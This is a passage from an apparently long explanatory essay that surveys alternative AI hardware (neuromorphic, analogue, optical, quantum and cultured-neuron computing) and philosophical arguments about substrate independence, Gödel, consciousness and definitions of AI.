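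SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden, uses ordinary low-power processors instead. Each chip has 153 of them, plus accelerators for machine learning and spiking networks, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025). SpiNNcloud (2025), which made Sandia's machine, says it simulates 150 to 180 million neurons. A much larger machine, with 35,000 chips and over five million cores, began operating in Dresden in April 2025 (TU Dresden, *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems*, 2025).

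In November 2026, the company, now called Sparxity, installed a 656,640-core system at Jülich (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*). heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud* gives a peak of 3 × 10^17 operations per second for a system of that size. A single 72-chip Rubin rack performs about as many operations per second on two-byte numbers. Sparxity's machine should do better than the rack on irregular problems, where a GPU falls far short of its peak.

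Neuromorphic chips can also run language models. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 370 million parameters, adapted for the Loihi 2 chip, that needs no matrix multiplication. In preliminary results, it generated text up to three times as fast as conventional language models on a small GPU for portable devices, and used half the energy. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* cites an energy saving of up to tenfold from related work on several Loihi 2 chips. That work used 1.58-bit weights, each of which is −1, 0 or 1, so the chip can add, subtract or skip a number instead of multiplying.

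These comparisons change both the model and the chip, so they don't show how much of the saving comes from the chip. The baseline is also a small GPU serving few users, and batching makes a data-centre GPU much more efficient. The larger Apertus model has 190 times as many parameters as the one Abreu and colleagues used.

Keeping memory beside the processors takes up a lot of chip area, so large models need many chips. Spiking networks are also hard to train, because gradient descent needs outputs that change smoothly. A small change to a weight usually has no effect on whether a neuron fires, but sometimes it suddenly produces a spike. Researchers get around this by replacing the threshold with a smooth curve during training, which usually runs on GPUs.

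### Analogue and in-memory computing

An analogue chip can multiply and add without moving the weights. It stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which determines how much current flows at a given voltage. Suppose two cells on the same wire have conductances of 5 and 3 microsiemens, and the chip applies 0.2 volts to one and 0.1 volts to the other. The currents are 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 and 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 microamps, and the wire carries their sum, 1.3 microamps. A grid of such cells multiplies a matrix by a list of inputs in one step.

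In 2023, Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM transcribed speech this way, using a network of 45 million weights stored in 140 million memory cells on five chips. Its accuracy was close to that of the same network in software. The chips reached up to 1.24 × 10^13 operations per second per watt, about nine times the H100's peak for two-byte numbers, though at lower precision. With the same number of weights per chip, the larger Apertus model would need nearly 8,000 chips.

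Precision is a persistent problem because electrical noise changes the currents, no two cells are identical, and the cells drift. In the type IBM used, conductance falls over time as t^−ν, where ν is often around 0.05. At that rate, a cell loses more than half its conductance between one second and one year after programming. Cells drift at different rates, so the chip can't fully correct for the loss by scaling up all its results equally.

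Developers can train a network to tolerate such errors. In 2025, Julian Büchel and colleagues at IBM adapted language models with up to 3.8 billion parameters to simulated analogue noise. The models performed about as well as digital versions with four-bit weights. This makes running a language model on analogue hardware plausible. Training one is harder because it requires adjusting each weight many times by tiny amounts, and the cells are slow to write, hard to set precisely and prone to wearing out.

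*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) proposes designing algorithms and chips together around what the circuits physically do, instead of making the circuits imitate exact arithmetic. This could make some of the analogue chip's errors useful to the computation, if anyone finds algorithms that benefit from them.

### Optical processors

An optical processor uses light to multiply and add. It encodes a number in the strength of a beam, multiplies it by passing the beam through a component that weakens it by a set fraction, and adds several beams at a detector. Beams can cross without disturbing each other, and different colours can carry separate calculations through the same component.

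In 2025, the company Lightmatter published results from a processor with four optical grids, each 128 by 128. The processor ran the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT, and it played Atari games, which shows that optical arithmetic can be accurate enough for real networks. It performed 6.55 × 10^13 operations per second on about 80 watts, or 8 × 10^11 per joule. This is a little over half the H100's peak efficiency, so the results don't show that optical arithmetic saves energy.

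Most of the difficulty comes from converting signals. Memory is electronic, so the processor must turn stored numbers into light and the results back into digital numbers. A 128 by 128 grid performs 16,384 multiplications for 128 inputs and 128 outputs, or 64 multiplications per conversion. Larger grids perform more multiplications per conversion, but they also lose more light and accumulate more errors.

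This calculation assumes that the weights stay in place. The larger Apertus model would fill more than four million grids, so a machine with fewer grids would have to keep loading new weights from memory, the same bottleneck that slows GPUs. In 2025, Microsoft researchers avoided some of the conversions by sending signals repeatedly around a loop of optical and analogue electronic parts. They projected that this approach could be more than a hundred times as efficient as GPUs, but their prototype classified only small pictures of digits and clothing, using a network of a few thousand weights.

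### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing the state of 50 qubits takes 2^50 numbers, or about 10^15, and each extra qubit doubles that count. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes a project that simulated a 50-qubit computer on JUPITER. At 16 bytes each, the numbers would fill 18 petabytes, more than three times JUPITER's memory, so a simulation has to store them more compactly.

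Describing the state of 50 qubits can take about 10^15 ordinary numbers, but measuring the qubits yields only 50 bits. A quantum algorithm is useful only if it makes the possibilities that lead to wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do this for relatively few problems. Shor's algorithm finds prime factors exponentially faster than any published method for ordinary computers, and quantum computers should also be very good at simulating molecules and materials. The gain for searching through unsorted possibilities is only quadratic, so searching a million million of them takes about a million steps.

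Slow hardware can easily cancel a quadratic speedup. Suppose a quantum computer with error correction performs 10^5 steps per second and an ordinary chip performs 10^15. The two take the same time, about 28 hours, to search 10^20 possibilities. The ordinary chip is faster on any smaller search.

Quantum machine learning faces further obstacles. Loading training text into a quantum computer takes about as many steps as reading it, which can cancel out the time the quantum algorithm saves. In many quantum circuits, the gradients used for training shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Some promised gains have also disappeared. In 2018, for example, Ewin Tang found an algorithm for ordinary computers that recommends products and removed the exponential advantage of a well-known quantum one.

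Joseph Bowles and colleagues at the quantum computing company Xanadu tested 12 popular quantum learning models on 160 small datasets in 2024. Standard non-quantum models generally did better. The quantum models were often just as accurate, or more accurate, without entanglement, a distinctively quantum connection between qubits. Quantum learning has a proven advantage when the data is itself quantum, such as the states produced in a physics experiment, but that is very different from learning to write or reason.

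Existing quantum computers are also small and make frequent errors. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. In 2024, Google used it to show that combining more physical qubits into one protected qubit could lower the error rate, a method large machines will depend on. In 2025, Google used the chip to calculate a property of a quantum system 13,000 times faster than the company estimated a leading supercomputer could. This is good evidence that quantum computers can be useful scientific instruments, but there is no comparable result for AI.

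### Living neurons

Human brains show that nerve cells can support human-level intelligence, but this doesn't settle whether engineers can make cultured cells do useful work. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022) grew human and mouse neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes delivered electrical pulses whose position and frequency indicated where the ball was. Activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down.

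When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, predictable pulse. When it missed, they received four seconds of random stimulation. Kagan and colleagues expected the cells to change their activity in ways that made their input more predictable. They compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen over 399 sessions. Some sessions were controls, which used dishes without cells, cultures that received no information about the game, or a paddle driven by random noise. Only the cultures that received game information improved. In a second experiment, cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback did not improve, so the position signals alone don't explain the learning.

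The improvement was small. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* reports an average rally of 1.0 to 1.1 hits after learning, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 by chance. The task was also easy, since a program needs only one rule, which is to move the paddle up if the ball is above it and down otherwise.

The word "sentience" in the title caused more controversy than the results. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers disputed the claim that the cells displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had used the word in a technical sense, which the original paper defines as "responsive to sensory impressions". A thermostat arguably meets that definition, so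 the critics were right that the title would mislead most readers, but their objection does not weaken the evidence that the cells learned.

Cortical Labs, the company behind the experiment, now sells a computer called the CL1. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that each unit holds about 800,000 neurons and keeps them alive for up to six months. In a demonstration, 200,000 neurons and a standard learning algorithm together clumsily played the shooting game Doom. The algorithm received information about the game and chose how to stimulate the cells, and the cells' activity controlled the character.

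According to Scientific American, the combination did better than the algorithm alone. Cognitive Wonderland found no test in which the algorithm controlled the character directly, and suspects that the algorithm would have played better that way. Cortical Labs says, without giving figures, that performance kept improving after it froze the part of the software that chose the stimulation, which suggests that the cells learned something.

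Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues reported a more systematic test in *Embodied Neurocomputation* (May 2026). They used 26 cultures to steer a simulated agent towards food on a 6-by-6 grid. The cells received one of three signals, depending on whether the food was to the left, ahead, or to the right or behind. They could turn the agent left or right or move it forward. The researchers tried about 1,300 ways of encoding the signals over 4,000 hours and found 12 that reliably led to learning. With these, the cultures scored higher than a deep Q-network, a standard learning program, given the same number of steps.

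This suggests that cultured neurons can learn from few examples. But the longest trials had only 150 steps. A program can run thousands of steps of such a simple simulation in a second, while the cells have to learn in real time. The 4,000-hour search for a good encoding also used far more experience than the final trials did.

In August 2026, NUS Medicine (2026) announced a rack of 20 CL1 units in Singapore and presented it as a way to expand AI with less power. Each unit draws about 25 watts, according to *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026). The rack's efficiency also depends on how much work it does. Each unit has 800,000 neurons and uses about 130,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain, presumably because most of the power goes to electronics and life support. Hala Point uses less than a tenth as much power per neuron as the CL1, although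 its neurons are much simpler.

Larger cultures could spread this overhead over more cells, but they would need far more electrodes to exchange information with a computer, and a way to supply oxygen and nutrients to the cells in the middle. No one can copy what one culture has learned into another, so the learning is lost when the cells die. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) puts the technology years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips. The cultures may be useful much sooner for testing drugs on neurons that are doing a task.

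### Why the dominance of GPUs proves little

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Researchers knew how to train neural networks with backpropagation in the 1980s. The method became dominant only after 2012, when AlexNet's developers used it to train their network on two GPUs made for games.

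The transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced earlier networks partly because it can process all the words of a training text in parallel, which is what GPUs do best. Chip makers responded by adding circuits and number formats for transformers, which made other designs more expensive to try. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lock in transformers over alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a whole passage by refining it in several rounds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, even researchers who simulate brains have moved from specialised supercomputers to GPUs, and can now fit an insect-sized nervous system on a single GPU.

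Transformers on GPUs have had enormous investment, while spiking networks on Loihi 2 have had very little. The poor results from neuromorphic, analogue and optical hardware so far are therefore weak evidence that it could not support advanced AI. Underinvestment is a less convincing explanation for the limits of quantum computers, because the difficulty of loading data and the small number of known speed-ups are not due to a lack of tuning. For living neurons, the main obstacles are biological.

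New hardware also has to compete with chips that keep improving. If the energy efficiency of leading AI chips continues to rise by 40% a year, a rival that uses half as much energy today will lose its lead in about two years unless it improves too, and a tenfold advantage will last about seven. Buyers who switch must also rewrite software that took years to develop. These are commercial reasons to expect GPUs and similar chips to run the first human-level systems, if such systems arrive soon, but they are weak evidence about what other hardware could eventually do.

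The energy figures below count operations of different precision, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Hardware | Large system | Energy | Maturity | Most capable AI task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and similar accelerators | Clusters of 100,000 chips or more | Up to 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule (Rubin, two-byte numbers) | Mass production | Research mathematics, such as the Navier–Stokes proof |
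| Neuromorphic chips | 35,000 chips (SpiNNaker2, Dresden) | Half that of a small GPU on a small language model (Loihi 2, preliminary) | Research machines and early sales | Generating text with 370 million parameters |
| Analogue in-memory chips | 5 chips with 140 million memory cells in use (IBM) | Up to 1.2 × 10^13 operations per joule | Mostly prototypes | Transcribing speech |
| Optical processors | Four 128 by 128 grids (Lightmatter) | 8 × 10^11 operations per joule | Prototypes | Running BERT and playing Atari games |
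| Quantum computers | 105 qubits (Willow) | No meaningful figure for AI | Research machines | Sorting small datasets into categories |
| Living neurons | 20 CL1 units (Singapore) | About 25 watts per 800,000 neurons | Early sales, mainly for research | Finding food on a 6 by 6 grid; Doom with the help of an algorithm |

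## Whether the material matters in principle

If thinking depends on something that only living cells have, no amount of computing power will let chips match people. Substrate independence is the thesis that thinking does not depend on any one material. The argument that a digital computer could perform as well as a person has three premises:

1. How well a system performs a cognitive task depends on how its inputs, internal states and outputs are related, including how quickly the outputs follow.
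2. A computer can calculate the physical processes that produce these relations in the brain, as accurately as the task requires.
3. A digital computer can do so with a feasible amount of time, memory and energy.

If all three are true, a digital computer can match human performance.

Premise 1 comes from functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a pain because of what causes it, how it affects other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam developed this view in the 1960s by comparing minds to Turing machines, abstract computers that consist only of rules for moving from one state to the next. He argued that mental states are multiply realisable, meaning that physically different systems can share them. An octopus can presumably feel pain, for example, although its nervous system is very unlike a person's. Similarly, a turnstile that opens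 after two coins needs a state that means "one coin received", but this state can be the position of a lever, the charge on a capacitor or a number in a chip's memory.

Some philosophers doubt that nature contains many real cases of multiple realisation. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that the standard examples, such as vision in people and octopuses, don't show two systems doing the same thing in relevantly different ways. Their objection matters for Putnam's theory of mental states, but the argument about performance requires much less, since a machine can find an equally good proof without sharing a mathematician's mental states. If a task is a relation between inputs and outputs, as Carlsmith defines it, premise 1 is hard to deny. Most objections are to premises 2 and 3.

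Support for premise 2 comes from physics. The brain is a physical system, and computers can approximate the equations that physicists use to describe such systems. The strongest form of this claim is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which states that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed it as an extension of the Church–Turing thesis, which covers only procedures that a person could carry out by following fixed rules. The principle is an unproven conjecture about nature.

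### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never derives a contradiction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". The system cannot prove G, so G is true. Gödel also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

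The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose concluded that human understanding is not computable. Their argument starts with a machine that can prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove. The machine could not prove its own consistency, but a mathematician who studied it could see that it was consistent, and would then know something the machine could not prove. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises the argument as the claim that people can know that almost any consistent formal system is consistent. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) says the argument is that people escape incompleteness because they can see that Gödel's sentences are true.

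The argument fails because it assumes the mathematician can see that the machine is consistent. The mathematician can prove only that *if* the machine is consistent, G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the machine is consistent, and a machine that reproduced everything a human brain can do would be far too complicated for anyone to check. Putnam made this objection in 1960. Mathematicians have also been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

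People also make mistakes, and as Alan Turing pointed out in 1947, Gödel's theorem does not limit what a fallible machine can say. A program that guesses, learns and corrects itself can assert G, as a person can, though it may sometimes be wrong. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) adds that if human reasoning is modelled as a finite formal system, Gödel's theorem limits it in the same way.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) gives a more unusual reply to Putnam's objection. Gödel's theorem rules out a system's proof of a single sentence stating that none of its derivations ends in a contradiction. The paper argues that consistency requires only something weaker, a method that takes any derivation and proves that it does not end in a contradiction. Standard arithmetic can verify such a method for itself. On this account, a machine can check its own reasoning, but the reply depends on accepting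 a different definition of consistency from the usual one, which Putnam's objection uses.

Gödel's theorem also doesn't by itself limit how well a computer can perform. A person gives only finitely many answers in a lifetime, and any finite list of answers is computable, if only by an impossibly large lookup table. Lucas and Penrose would therefore need to show that every program of practical size falls short, which the theorem doesn't do.

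### Quantum processes in the brain

If human understanding is not computable, the brain must contain a physical process that computers can't simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't include such a process, because a conventional computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time. Quantum computation in the brain would therefore cast doubt on premise 3 but not premise 2, and engineers could build AI on quantum computers. Penrose therefore had to propose new physics, in which gravity makes quantum superpositions (combinations of two or more states) collapse in a way that no computer can reproduce.

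Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help support cells from inside. In their theory, the proteins in a microtubule enter a superposition of two shapes, and its collapse influences the neuron. The superposition has to last long enough to affect thought. This is difficult in a warm, wet brain because contact with surrounding particles destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence.

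In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how quickly a quantum superposition in the brain would be destroyed. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and at rest would have all of these ions on both sides of the membrane at once, and a single collision between one of them and another particle would destroy the superposition. One ion avoids collisions for about 10^-14 seconds, so the first collision among a million ions comes after about 10^-20 seconds. Tegmark calculated that a superposition in microtubules would last 10^-13 seconds. The brain processes behind thought take a thousandth to a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

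In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accepted that superpositions of whole neurons are unlikely, but argued that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model of microtubules. He had considered a wave in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, roughly the width of a microtubule. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, the two superposed states are separated by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, seven orders of magnitude less. The survival time in Tegmark's formula is inversely proportional to this distance, so using the smaller distance accounts for most of the difference between his result and theirs.

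| Superposition | Survival time, Tegmark | Survival time, Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron both firing and at rest | 10^-20 to 10^-19 seconds | No new estimate |
| A microtubule | 10^-13 seconds | 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds |
| A microtubule shielded by ordered water and a gel | No estimate | 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds |

The reply weakens Tegmark's calculation but does not show that the theory works. In Hagan and colleagues' own example, a superposition of a billion proteins would have to last half a second before gravity made it collapse, 5,000 times longer than their corrected estimate allows. Larger groups would collapse sooner, but they would also have to stay coherent until then. The longest survival times depend on shielding that nobody has shown to work this way in living neurons. Other calculations also differ widely. *Quantum Models of Mind* lists 10^-9 seconds for one model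 of a microtubule's surroundings and 10^-16 seconds for another. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) agrees with Tegmark that large-scale coherence in the brain is very implausible.

Even with a long-lived superposition, Penrose's conclusion would still require evidence that gravity causes the collapse, that the collapse is not computable, and that the brain uses it to think.

### Models that nobody can obtain

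Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept that the brain is entirely physical but deny that anyone can model it well enough. To simulate a brain under the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a physicist would first have to write down its equations and measure its starting state. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could do either, because the brain has roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one brain's path through one set of circumstances.

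Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines can't learn human intelligence from data, because people and their environments are non-ergodic. In a non-ergodic process, the average over many cases can differ from what happens to any one case over time. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player, who wins half the rounds, loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Machine learning relies on future cases resembling the training data, and they think that in human life this never holds.

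The point about particles is correct, but it only rules out building AI by measuring a brain and copying it. Chess programs beat the best human players, and their developers didn't need to measure a player's brain to build them.

The argument from non-ergodicity would apply to people too. They also learn from limited experience and then face new situations, so a changing world can't by itself make competence impossible. Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify something that brains do to cope with novelty and show that no program can do it. Their argument about missing equations doesn't show that, since brains don't have those equations either.

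### Energy as an objection to premise 3

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that the idea of substrate independence leaves out energy. Real information processing needs energy, and how much it needs depends on the material, so the processing depends on the material too. This is easy to miss with Turing machines, which are mathematical abstractions and use no energy. Thagard gives examples from engineering and biology. A neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow and fragile to be useful, while neuromorphic chips can do some tasks with far less energy than conventional ones. Cooking may have allowed human ancestors to evolve larger brains by making food easier to digest.

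He admits that the argument isn't strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. His examples show that the material affects how much energy a computation uses and how fast it runs, which refutes the claim that any material would do in practice. But two chips running the same program still give the same answers, even if one uses ten times as much electricity. Premise 3 requires only that digital computers be efficient enough, not that they be as efficient as brains or that every material work.

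Whether computers are efficient enough depends on how much of the brain's detail a machine must reproduce. Thagard cites an estimate that a brain-sized network would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers. Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s would need only about 714 watts at an H100's peak efficiency. If a machine had to track the brain's chemistry at 10^25 FLOP/s, one copy would need about 7 terawatts at the same efficiency, more than a third of humanity's energy supply, and Thagard's objection would succeed in practice. He concludes only that nobody should assume human thought will transfer to a computer, not that AI is impossible.

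### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

The three premises imply that a suitable program could run, but not that anyone can find it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human cognition is a form of computation, and even that a computer could run it quickly. But they claim to prove that learning it from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow explosively with the complexity of the situations involved. For example, a method that takes 2^n steps needs about a thousand steps when n is 10, but when n is 100 it would take a Rubin chip ten million years.

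Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer who receives perfect examples of how people behave in different situations. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and doesn't have to succeed every time. The goal is to find a program of limited size that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. If there are 100 possible behaviours and people might show five of them in a given situation, chance is 5%, and the program has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex.

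Van Rooij and colleagues connect this to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In Hirahara's problem, a computer receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. Either some small, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the computer has to determine which is true. If the engineer had a fast learning method, the computer could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A score well above chance would mean that a perfect program exists. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineer has no fast learning method.

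Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the examples in Hirahara's problem, which can follow almost any pattern. Human behaviour is much more structured. A record of chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew, and leaves open whether a fast method can learn human behaviour.

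Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that computers can't learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though they have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. A successful learning method also has built-in tendencies that suit its subject. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because they detect the same small features everywhere in an image.

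This objection defeats the proof as published. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human-like behaviour is easy to learn, and a proof that used the actual structure of that behaviour could still succeed. But such a proof would be hard even to begin, because nobody has a precise mathematical description of human behaviour.

The existence of people is also evidence that some physical process can find a human-level design. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if producing human-level organisms were intractable, either their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely or P = NP. P = NP would mean that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which most experts doubt. Evolution didn't learn from recorded human behaviour, though, so it isn't a direct counterexample to the theorem. It may also have used far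 more computation than engineers have available, as Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP suggests.

### The evidence from mathematics

Mathematics was Penrose's main example of human insight, and AI systems now do original work in it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave AI models a week to answer ten research-level questions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about when a function built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said the proof-checking language Lean had verified the proof by the time he woke up. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September.

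These results count strongly against the idea that solving hard mathematical problems requires something no computer can do. They don't refute the strict Gödel argument, because none of them involves a machine establishing its own consistency. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) notes that Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity, and suggests that machines can learn at least part of intuition. A defender of Penrose could ask for more than proofs of existing conjectures. In *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*, the blogger ejhong asked an AI model what Penrose might say requires understanding. One of its answers was inventing a new mathematical framework, as Georg Cantor did with his theory of infinite sets.

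The proofs also count against part of Landgrebe and Smith's case, their argument that high test scores are weak evidence of ability because models may have seen the answers in training. In one audit they cite, OpenAI examined 138 programming problems from a popular test and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. An unsolved problem has no published answer for a model to memorise, although the model may know closely related work. But success in mathematics is only weak evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's main claim, because mathematics has explicit rules and their claim concerns open-ended situations such as conversation.

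The formal result from van Rooij and colleagues concerns imitation of people, but a machine can prove a theorem without behaving like a person, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble human ones. Yet van Rooij and colleagues conclude more broadly that any AI systems built in the near future will be mere "decoys", even for single capacities such as reasoning and problem-solving. That is no longer believable as a claim about what machines can achieve in mathematics, though these systems could still be poor models of human thought.

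New theorems don't show how long superpositions last in microtubules. They also don't refute Thagard's point about efficiency, since the Navier–Stokes search may have used as much energy as a brain uses in thousands of years. They don't settle what a machine understands, either. Avigad argues in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) that mathematicians ultimately want understanding as well as true statements, and a computer can verify a proof that no person yet finds illuminating.

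### Performance and consciousness

A machine could do everything a person does without having any experiences. The philosopher John Searle started from this possibility in his best-known argument. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers convince people outside that the person knows Chinese, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought that specific biological processes cause consciousness and that simulating them would not produce it, just as simulating digestion would not digest a meal.

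The neuroscientist Anil Seth has more recently argued that consciousness may depend on being alive. In his account, the brain's basic job is to keep the body alive, and feelings arise from its predictions about the body's internal state. He also doubts that anyone can separate what a neuron computes from what it does to stay alive, the way an engineer can separate software from a chip. Seth presents this as a serious possibility, not as established.

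The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reaches a similar position in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* without giving up functionalism. Even if only functional organisation matters, that organisation may include fine details of how living cells work. A conventional computer could then run a program that describes those details without itself being organised that way.

None of these views implies a limit on what machines can do. In Searle's story, for example, the room answers every question correctly. Under the Gödel argument, by contrast, a computer cannot produce all the right outputs. If the argument were sound, computers would be limited in performance as well as consciousness, so *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* lists it among objections about inputs and outputs.

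David Chalmers has made the best-known case that silicon could be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person behaves in the same way. The surgeons then replace the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon. If the final brain has no experiences, the person's experiences must have disappeared along the way. They could have vanished when a single neuron was replaced, which seems arbitrary, or faded gradually while the person went on sincerely describing bright colours and sharp pains. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that consciousness depends on the brain's organisation rather than its material.

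In *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* (Is consciousness independent of the substrate?), Poczobut contrasts Chalmers's view with Thagard's view that simulated thinking may lack consciousness just as simulated waves lack wetness. Thagard also doubts that chips could replace neurons, because they are larger, run at different speeds and need a different energy supply. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik artificial heart in 1982, and artificial hearts are still only temporary replacements. These difficulties might never be overcome, but Chalmers asks what would happen if the parts did work.

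A better reply for a supporter of Seth is that if a neuron's contribution includes its metabolism, a chip that copies only its signals leaves out part of what matters, and identical behaviour doesn't show otherwise. Searle accepted that experience might fade while the person's speech stayed the same. Chalmers considers this absurd, but no behavioural test could decide between them, because both describe a person whose behaviour never changes.

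## Definitions of AI in research

A definition of AI can refer to a system's material, its design, the resources it uses or its performance. A hardware-neutral definition leaves out material and design but may still limit resources such as time or memory.

### Turing's machines and Bostrom's superintelligence

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Because the messages are typed, appearance and voice don't affect the result.

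Turing then had to decide which machines could play. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including experimental ones whose builders couldn't explain how their machine worked, as is largely true of today's neural networks. He also wanted to exclude people born in the usual way. But biologists might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and Turing was not inclined to call that constructing a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers.

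Turing argued that allowing only digital computers in the imitation game excludes less than it seems to. A digital computer with enough memory and speed can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, and it doesn't have to be electrical. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century, would have used wheels and cards. The restriction does exclude living tissue, however well it performs. Turing conceded that the restriction would be unsatisfactory if digital computers played the game badly.

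A machine that thinks could also fail the game. A person pretending to be a computer would soon fail because their arithmetic was too slow, and a machine that thinks in its own way might likewise be unable to pass for a person. Turing accepted this because he needed only a test that was hard to pass without thinking. The test has no hardware requirements, but Turing predicted how much memory a machine would need to do well. He expected that by about 2000, computers with 10^9 bits of memory (125 megabytes) would fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes. The larger Apertus model needs more than a thousand times as much memory.

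Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence covers any intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. It allows any hardware, including one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and does not require consciousness.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a conversation in real time. A company could partly fix this performance problem by appointing a good spokesperson, but whether it is an intellect seems to depend on how it is organised. Bostrom doesn't define "intellect", so his definition contains an unstated condition about implementation, even though it is meant to leave implementation open.

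### Definitions that build in a design

In 1976, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that intelligence requires a physical symbol system. Such a system stores symbols as physical patterns, combines them into expressions, and creates, copies and changes those expressions. For example, a program could store "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal" and derive "Socrates is mortal". The proposal restricts how an intelligent system is designed but allows its symbols to be made of any material.

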